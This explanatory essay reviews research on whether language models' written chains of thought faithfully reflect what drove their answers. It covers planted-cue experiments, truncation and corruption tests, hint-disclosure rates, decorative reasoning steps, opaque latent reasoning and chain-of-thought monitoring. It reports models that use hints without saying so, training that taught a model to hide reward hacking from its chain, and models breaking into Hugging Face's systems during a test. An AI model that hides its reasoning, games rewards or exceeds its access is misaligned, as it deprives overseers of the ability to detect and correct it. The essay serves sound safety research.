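An explanation can be correct and convincing but still unfaithful. Barez and colleagues recount an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked how it had added 36 and 59. It described adding the digits column by column and carrying the 1, but researchers who traced its internal computation found that it had partly used something like a lookup table for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". Haiku gave this explanation after answering, so it wasn't strictly a chain of thought, but a chain written before the answer can have the same fault.

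A chain of thought can also be wrong but faithful. If a model multiplies the wrong numbers, writes down that multiplication and gives the result as its answer, the chain accurately records the mistake. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between its measures of unfaithfulness and whether the answers were correct.

A chain can be unfaithful in two ways. The model may have given the same answer whatever it had written in the chain, or the chain may leave out something that influenced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tests for these separately, because a chain can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the layout of a prompt pushes a model toward option (A), and the model writes an argument for (A) and follows it to its answer. The answer depends on the chain, which doesn't mention the layout.

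### Cues that the chains left out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and three colleagues tested for such omissions by planting a cue in the prompt that was unrelated to the right answer. They then checked whether the cue changed the model's answer and whether the chain mentioned it. In one version, they ordered the options in the prompt's examples so that the right answer was always (A). *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Turpin co-wrote, reports that models then tended to argue for (A) on a new question.

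Barez and colleagues write that this reordering lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, and that the chains of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 never mentioned it. But in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) report a drop of only 4.7 points for Claude 1.0 with the always-(A) cue. The 36% is best read as a worst case, since it may come from GPT-3.5 or from a different cue. Turpin's team also tested prompts in which the user suggested an answer.

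Chua and colleagues tested nine cues on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with each cue pointing to a wrong answer. They measured how much more often the model gave that answer with the cue than without it. These are five of the results, in percentage points:

| Cue | Increase in the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| An argument for the wrong answer, which the user says may not be correct | 67 |
| A black square that marks the right option in the exemplars and a wrong one in the question | 52 |
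| An exemplar that gives the wrong answer to the same question | 36 |
| A user who suggests the wrong answer | 23 |
| An irrelevant fact about the first letter of the wrong option | 14 |

The researchers then read 1,040 responses that had followed a cue, some of them from fine-tuned versions of the model. For most cues, no chain mentioned the cue at all. GPT-3.5 mentioned the user's suggestion in 4% of cases and the supplied argument in another 4%.

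One question was about the effects of an oil spill. Without a cue, GPT-3.5 wrote that oil reduces the nutrients available to plants, which supported option A. With a cue toward B, it wrote that oil can break down and increase those nutrients. Each argument looks reasonable by itself, so someone who read only one couldn't tell whether a cue had affected the answer.

Chua and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to reason the same way whether or not the user suggested an answer. This cut the effect of the user's suggestion by 86% on new tasks, and the effect of the eight other cues by 37% on average. The fine-tuned model still almost never mentioned a cue. Its chains became more faithful because the cues influenced its answers less, so they left out less of what drove those answers.

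### Is an incomplete chain unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that tests with planted cues mislabel incomplete chains as unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that influenced a computation spread across a whole network, so a chain may omit the cue and still describe part of the real reasoning.

They first repeated the usual test on three small models. When a cue changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains did not mention the cue. This figure is rough because the model used to search the chains for mentions found only 31% of the ones people had found.

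They then measured how much of the cue's influence went through the chain. Let x be the question and c the chain the model writes for it. Let x′ be the same question with a cue added, and c′ the chain the model writes for that version. If p is the probability the model gives to the answer the cue points to, then

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers removed the cue from the question but kept the chain it had led to. When the cue said that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains didn't mention the professor. The chains therefore carried part of the cue's influence and didn't just justify an answer the model had already reached.

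Zaman and Srivastava also found that sampling more chains often produced one that mentioned the cue. With 16 chains, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once about 90% of the time. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra chains hardly helped when the cue was a black square or a hidden label. This is a weaker reason to trust that a chain shows what drove the answer, since people usually read only one.

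Their main point seems right, because a cue missing from the chain doesn't prove that the written steps played no part in the answer. But whether that is reassuring depends on why someone is reading the chain. An incomplete chain may be enough to show whether a model can follow an argument. But someone checking whether the model is deferring to the user or relying on a stereotype needs to know about the influence the chain omits.

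### Cutting and corrupting the chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether answers depend on the chain at all. They collected 100 chains for each question from an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains averaged four sentences. The researchers then changed them in four ways:

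- Early answering: cut the chain off after each sentence and ask for the answer.
- Adding mistakes: put an error into one sentence and have the model continue from there.
- Paraphrasing: reword the start of the chain and have the model continue.
- Filler tokens: replace the whole chain with dots.

If the answer stays the same when the chain is cut short or contains a mistake, the model probably wasn't relying on it. To score early answering, the researchers plotted how often the model already gave its eventual answer at each point in the chain. Suppose the results for a set of four-sentence chains are:

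| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as with the full chain | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

If the whole chain has length 1, each sentence covers a quarter of it. The area under the curve is the width of each strip times its average height, added up:

0.25 × (0.45 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.95) = 0.70

The area over the curve is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. *CASE* (2026) uses the same definition. This score would be 0 if the model always gave its final answer before seeing any of the chain, and a higher score means that the answer depends more on the chain. Lanham and colleagues calculated the score separately for each chain length and averaged the results, giving more weight to common lengths.

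The table shows the scores for both early answering and added mistakes, along with accuracy in percent without and with chain of thought:

| Question set | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 → 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 → 43 |
| MMLU (exams) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 → 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 → 66 |
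| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 → 63 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 → 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 → 90 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 → 96 |

The chain changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA but less than 10% on each of the three school science sets.

A mistake inserted into the chain of thought affected the model's answer to one AQuA question. The question says that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and asks what percentage of the population own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the chain, the model continued from the mistake and calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

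Paraphrasing the chain of thought barely changed accuracy, which is evidence against useful information being hidden in the wording. Filler text didn't raise accuracy, though it does help some newer models.

Lanham and colleagues report little correlation between how much the answers depended on the chain and how much the chain improved accuracy. The figures in their table give a correlation of about 0.7 for early answering, but it drops to about −0.1 without AQuA, one of the eight datasets. On LogiQA, the chain changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have corrected about as many answers as it spoiled.

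### Do larger models ignore their chains?

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes using a simpler measure, how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, models relied less on the chain when they were larger or the problems were easier. The researchers concluded that larger, more capable models often reason less faithfully.

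Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a similar trend in Llama 2 but questioned what the measure shows. A weak model may pick option (A) almost regardless of the question, so it gives the same answer with and without a chain and looks unfaithful. To correct for this, they divided the share of matching answers by how often the model picked the same letter after they shuffled the options. Accuracy accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the corrected score (R² = 0.74).

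The uncorrected score barely correlated with accuracy (R² of 0.025), so this result doesn't directly show that the original scores merely reflected accuracy. But high accuracy limits the original measure too. If a model answers a fraction a of the questions correctly without a chain and a fraction b with one, it must be right both times on at least a + b − 1 of them. On ARC Easy, both fractions are 96%, so at least 92% of the answers must match, and the chain could have changed at most 8%, however faithful it was. On AQuA, where the fractions are 28% and 43%, there is no such limit.

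A chain is not necessarily unfaithful if the model could have answered without it. A person who can solve a problem in their head can still write down the steps they used. Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may likewise hold the information in the chain in their parameters and use it even when they don't write it out. Lanham and colleagues also write that reasoning produced after the conclusion can still be faithful.

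*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives some evidence that whether a model needs its chain is a separate question from whether the chain is true. The model most often gave the same answer with and without a chain when it already strongly favoured one, but its reasoning was more likely to be unfaithful when its initial preference was weak. Early answering is therefore a good test of whether the model needs the chain, but a poor test of whether the chain truly describes how the model reached its answer. Testing that requires another way to find out how the model reached its answer, which Lanham and colleagues say they did not have.

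### Does splitting the question help?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether splitting a question makes reasoning more faithful. They used a model from the Claude 1.3 family and 1,200 questions from HotpotQA, StrategyQA, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. In one method, the model wrote subquestions and answers in a single chain. In the other, factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate prompt that didn't include the original question. For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model answered separately when each band formed (1996 and 2004), then combined the answers.

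The idea behind the separate prompts is that a cue in the original question can't affect the answer to a subquestion if the model doesn't see it there. The results were:

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one chain | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Early-answering score (0–100) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
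| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |

Factored decomposition did best on all three measures of faithfulness, but its accuracy was 4.2 points lower than chain of thought's. Few-shot prompting without reasoning scored 79.7%, so factored decomposition lost about two-thirds of the accuracy gain from chain of thought.

When the model wrote the subquestions in a single chain, mistakes in the reasoning changed three times as many answers as with ordinary chain of thought. Accuracy was almost the same, so it can't explain the difference. But the user's suggestion also swayed the model more than before. The method made answers depend more on the written reasoning but didn't protect that reasoning from outside influence. Separate prompts seem to have provided that protection, though the experiment covered only one model.

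### Contradictions without planted cues

Planted cues and edited chains are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions by asking each one in both directions. A model that says X is not south of Y should normally say that Y is south of X.

Gemini 2.5 Flash failed this test on a pair of questions about a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it correctly reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and answered no. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it reasoned that "south" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and answered no again. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63%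 of the time.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general tendency to favor yes or no on questions of that type. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and as low as 0.04% for a reasoning model.

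These rates are lower than the 3.2% to 19.6% reported in earlier versions of the study. The researchers have since removed additional ambiguous questions, and they estimate that about 2% of the remaining ones are still ambiguous. That ambiguity could explain a good part of the very low rates, but not the 13.5% rate.

Contradictory answers also don't prove that a model chose its answer first and justified it afterwards. The wording of a question may affect which facts the model recalls, and the model may then reason faithfully from those facts. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed a fact, such as a film's release date, but kept the same line of argument. In about 18%, it kept the same facts and changed the argument, which a difference in recall can't explain. The researchers also found signs inside the model that it leaned toward yes or no before it started reasoning. Together,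 these findings are fairly good evidence that models sometimes justify an answer they already favour, but they don't show how often this happens.

The same study found unsupported reasoning behind correct answers in competition mathematics. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n there are positive whole numbers a, b and c such that 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. With its reasoning mode off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upward, and gave the correct answer, n = 1. Nothing in the chain justified that step, and when the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new chat, it labelled the step invalid.

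### What a gain in accuracy implies

Chain of thought raised accuracy on AQuA by 15 points, so it must have changed at least 15% of the answers. Such a gain is evidence that some answers depend on the chain, but it is much weaker evidence that the chain includes everything that influenced them. A model can do a calculation correctly because it wrote out the steps, while a cue in the prompt also affects which method it chooses or how it interprets the question.

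How much a chain reveals about what drove the answer also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. In a long calculation, for example, the model probably used the intermediate results in the chain. It may not need the chain for an easy factual question or a matter of judgment, so a convincing explanation there is weaker evidence of how it decided.

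Arcuschin and colleagues recommend using chains of thought to reject answers more than to approve them. A visible error in the chain is a good reason to distrust the answer, but a chain with no visible errors may still omit the reason the model chose that answer.

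## Is the reasoning of models trained to reason more faithful?

Reasoning models mention a planted cue's influence on their answers more often than ordinary models do, but they still often omit it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), James Chua and Owain Evans told models that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When this changed the model's answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model.

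### How often do they disclose a hint?

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a broader test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, once as normal and once with a hint in the prompt. They used six kinds of hint:

| Hint | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor's opinion |
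| Consistency | An earlier reply of its own that already gives the answer |
| Visual pattern | A mark next to the right option in each exemplar |
| Metadata | A data record for the question that includes the answer |
| Grader code | The function that will score the answer |
| Unauthorized access | A message that it has broken into a system and found the answer |

The researchers counted a hint as used if the model switched from another answer to the hinted one. Some answers change between runs anyway, so they corrected for luck. For questions with n options, let p be the share of answers that switch to the hinted option and q the share that switch to any other option. If random switches spread evenly, the share of switches to the hinted option that the hint really caused is

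1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)

With four options, p = 20% and q = 4%, this number is 0.9. The researchers divided the raw disclosure rate by it, so a raw rate of 18% would become 20%.

On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The rates were lower, at 20% and 29%, for the two hints that a developer would worry about most, the grader code and the unauthorized access. Claude's chains were longer when they left the hint out (2,064 tokens on average) than when they mentioned it (1,439), so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

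Chen's team also tested whether more reinforcement learning would increase disclosure. When they rewarded a model only for right answers on hard problems, its disclosure rate at first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively. More training of this kind therefore seems unlikely to produce full disclosure by itself.

A further experiment rewarded the model for giving wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six versions it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. The training neither rewarded nor punished the model for mentioning the hint.

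### When the model can't do without the chain

The evaluation group METR thinks people have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from such tests. A model can act on "the answer is (A)" without reasoning about it, so we have little reason to expect the hint to appear in its chain. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR treats the chain as a tool for long or complicated thinking. On this view, the chain should be most informative when the model needs it.

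METR repeated an Anthropic test much like Chen's, but with 131 clues of varying difficulty. One clue is a note on a code change, which gives the answer as the length of a line of placeholder text plus 4,002. To get 4,056, the model has to count 54 characters. METR measured each clue's difficulty by having the model solve it immediately, and classed it as requiring a chain if the model gave the right answer a probability of 1% or less. The two tests differ in three main ways:

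| | Yanda Chen and colleagues | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Multiple choice | Math problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue |
| Clues | Easy to use without working | From very easy to ones that need a chain |
| What counts as faithful | The chain mentions the hint | The chain mentions the clue or shows every major step in working it out |

METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. In 21,272 responses with clues that required a chain of thought, METR found three where the model may have neither mentioned the clue nor shown the steps. Those three might be labelling errors.

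Part of the difference from Chen's results comes from METR's looser definition of faithfulness. In METR's example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, and later wonder what 16 plus 7 is. This counts as faithful because it includes every step of the calculation, even though the dream is made up. When METR required the chain to mention the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on difficult clues. Both studies found that models often leave out where an answer came from, but METR also found that they rarely leave out calculations they need to write down.

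METR then gave OpenAI's o3 each question and chain, without the clue, and had it judge whether the model had used one. On new prompts, o3 identified 99.3% of the responses that relied on a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. Even for the easiest clues, it detected 99% of the uses on average, so a monitor can detect that a model used a clue even when the chain never mentions it.

This was probably easier than spotting a hidden influence in ordinary use. The responses with clues were all to problems the model couldn't solve, while the others were to problems it could sometimes solve, so o3 may partly have been recognising failed attempts. A 3.8% false alarm rate is also high for detecting rare behavior. If one response in a hundred relied on a clue, only about a fifth of o3's alarms would be right.

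METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR acknowledges that this prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often, but its findings held up when it added prompts encouraging the models to be less open.

### Which steps affect the answer?

A chain can contain the steps a model needed along with many it didn't. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each step separately in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, whose revised version includes models from 2026. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, had the model answer immediately after it, and checked how much the probability of its original final answer changed. They did this with the earlier steps intact, and again with the numbers in those steps changed too.

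Let s be the step and C the steps before it, with s′ and C′ as the altered versions. If p is the probability of the original answer, the step's "true-thinking score" is

½ × ( |p(C, s) − p(C, s′)| + |p(C′, s) − p(C′, s′)| )

Suppose changing the step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.80 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they aren't. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.10 + 0.30) = 0.20. It includes the second comparison because a step can be informative even when the earlier steps already contain enough to get the answer.

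Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if changing it moves the probability by half a percentage point or less on average (a score of 0.005 or less). On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. The share was about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the effect came from a few steps. For a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, only 6.4% of steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3.

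Some of the decorative steps were checks. In one example, the researchers changed numbers earlier in the chain but left a correct check in place, and the model still gave a wrong answer. So a line such as "let me verify this" is weak evidence that the model's answer depends on the verification.

The percentages probably overstate how much of a chain is useless, though. The model has to answer right after the step being tested, so an early step can score low because the solution hasn't got far enough for it to matter. This fits the finding that later steps tended to score higher. A low-scoring step also isn't necessarily false, since it may repeat a calculation that the model did use.

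Deleting steps is a more direct test. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. The score therefore tracks which steps matter, and much of the chain was unnecessary for getting the answer.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened chains. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its chains shrank from 732 tokens to 488. Zhao and colleagues call this a 66% reduction, but 488 is about 67% of 732, so the chains became about a third shorter.

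### When training punishes the text

Reinforcement learning can also change how much a model's chain reveals about what the model is doing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *An Alien Mind* that rewarding only the result gives a model no direct incentive to hide anything in its chain. OpenAI therefore tries not to supervise the reasoning itself. If training also penalises the chain for mentioning a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it.

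Google described an accident of this kind in October 2026, when it published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, by Dragan and Popa. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts had reached the model's written reasoning by mistake. The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

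| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the chains | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the chain didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

After this training, the model apparently hacked more, and its chains of thought mentioned a much smaller share of the hacks. If the 26% rise in signs of hacking means 26% more hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the chains didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. The chains mentioned the other 80, so a reader could still see most of the hacks.

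Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty didn't take the reasoning into account. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. But the drop was measured in one small run that didn't feed into any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

The direction of the effect is less surprising, because OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already reported that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehavior in place and taught models to hide their intent. Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake more than once, according to the 2026 post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The post warns that such accidents can make bad behavior look unintentional, and that later models may inherit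 the habit if their training starts from the affected chains.

A chain of thought that never mentions shortcuts is hard to interpret without knowing how the company trained the model. The model may have stopped taking shortcuts, or it may only have stopped writing about them.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

Most users never see the original chain. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). When an OpenAI model solved a famous geometry problem in May 2026, the "chain of thought" the company released was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. A summary can lose information beyond whatever the chain itself left out, and the faithfulness studies above don't measure that further loss.

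*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined 14 reasoning models and found that most, apart from Claude, sometimes wrote passages in their raw reasoning that neither people nor other models could understand, then gave a clear answer. Accuracy fell by 53% when the models had to answer using only the readable parts, so at least some of the unreadable text helped them.

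Models may also need to write less because they can do more computation before each token. "OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns" (The Information, September 1, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times for each token instead of once. A 32-layer model that runs all its layers twice can do as many operations in a row as a 64-layer model.

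Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. However, the results of each loop are lists of numbers that people can't read.

The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that looping adds hidden computation before each token, just as extra layers do. It doesn't remove the written chain of thought, though some descriptions give that impression. A looped model may therefore need fewer written steps, but so may any larger model.

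How much this matters for Astra depends on the number of loops, which OpenAI hasn't published. The LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent…* reports Pachocki's clarification that Astra can't do substantially more hidden operations in a row than GPT-4 could. The post's guess is that Astra uses three or four loops. Huginn, a small research model, has run with 64, while the largest published looped model, with 20 billion parameters, uses two.

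Critics worry more about later models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), fears that companies will scale up the hidden part until a model reasons "entirely or almost entirely in latent space", meaning in its internal numbers. This concern is reasonable even if Astra is only slightly affected, because adding loops is much easier than training a deeper model. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a standard way for companies to measure how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing anything down.

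OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on September 3, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed this to the model's greater intelligence, not its architecture. He may be right, but Astra is both more capable and built differently, so the decline alone can't show which change caused it.

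Pachocki expects chains of thought to become harder to rely on, for three reasons. Models can do more without writing anything, they are better at controlling what they write, and their reasoning increasingly overlaps with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise.

### Can researchers read the hidden steps instead?

Some experimental models replace the entire written chain with internal states that the model feeds back into itself. Researchers had decoded these states and found what looked like reasoning, such as intermediate results in arithmetic. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested whether these patterns show how the models work in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*.

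They trained versions of GPT-2 with two such methods, Coconut and CODI. For comparison, they trained a third version that had the same number of extra positions but didn't feed its states back. The patterns appeared there too, and intermediate results were even easier to find in it than in CODI. They then removed the hidden thoughts and measured accuracy again (in percent):

| Model | Following links in a graph | Arithmetic (GSM8K) |
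|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 |
| No feedback | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 |

The thoughts mattered a great deal for arithmetic but hardly at all for the graph task, even though the researchers could decode sensible-looking patterns in both. Aswal and colleagues conclude that hidden thoughts are computation and shouldn't be mistaken for an explanation. These models are tiny by current standards, but the same caution probably applies to reading a looped model between its loops, where finding a plausible intermediate result doesn't show that the model used it.

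### Useful evidence or "mumblings"?

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts that reasoning models work better than ordinary ones. But she told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that the text they write "isn't necessarily faithful to what's going on", and that a lot of it isn't useful because "you can actually take it out". The results of Chen's team and of Zhao and colleagues support both points, though a step can be truthful even if the answer didn't need it.

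Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group also criticised ReAct, goes further and calls the chains "mumblings". He compares them to muttering words to jog one's memory, where the choice of words hardly matters. He thinks the extra text helps a model retrieve something like a solution from its training data. This fits the experiments in which models learned from irrelevant steps, but it fits METR's harder clues less well. A model that has to count 54 characters and add 4,002 can't use just any words, and the models in METR's test nearly always wrote the necessary steps or mentioned the clue.

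Pavel Izmailov, who works at Anthropic and New York University, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful chains. Chen's experiments mostly support his view, since training on right answers raised disclosure only up to a point.

By contrast, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and dismissed some of the critical studies as based on obsolete models. Newer models may well reason better, but that doesn't make their chains of thought more faithful. OpenAI's own results for Astra suggest that its chains are less faithful.

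Many researchers who value the chains make a more modest claim than Bubeck's. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and research institutes, calls them a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. That opportunity requires only that the chains often reveal something important. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehavior far more effectively than looking only at its actions and answers.

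In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. The chains didn't have to be complete to help with this, and investigators could compare them with records of what the models had done.

How much faithfulness matters also depends on whether there is another way to check the answer. Mitchell draws a comparison with AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein shapes, which is useful even though nobody can follow how it reaches a prediction. A mathematician can also check a proof without trusting the chain of thought that led to it. For a medical or legal judgment, the written reasons may be most of the evidence a reader has, so leaving out something that influenced the answer can do real harm.
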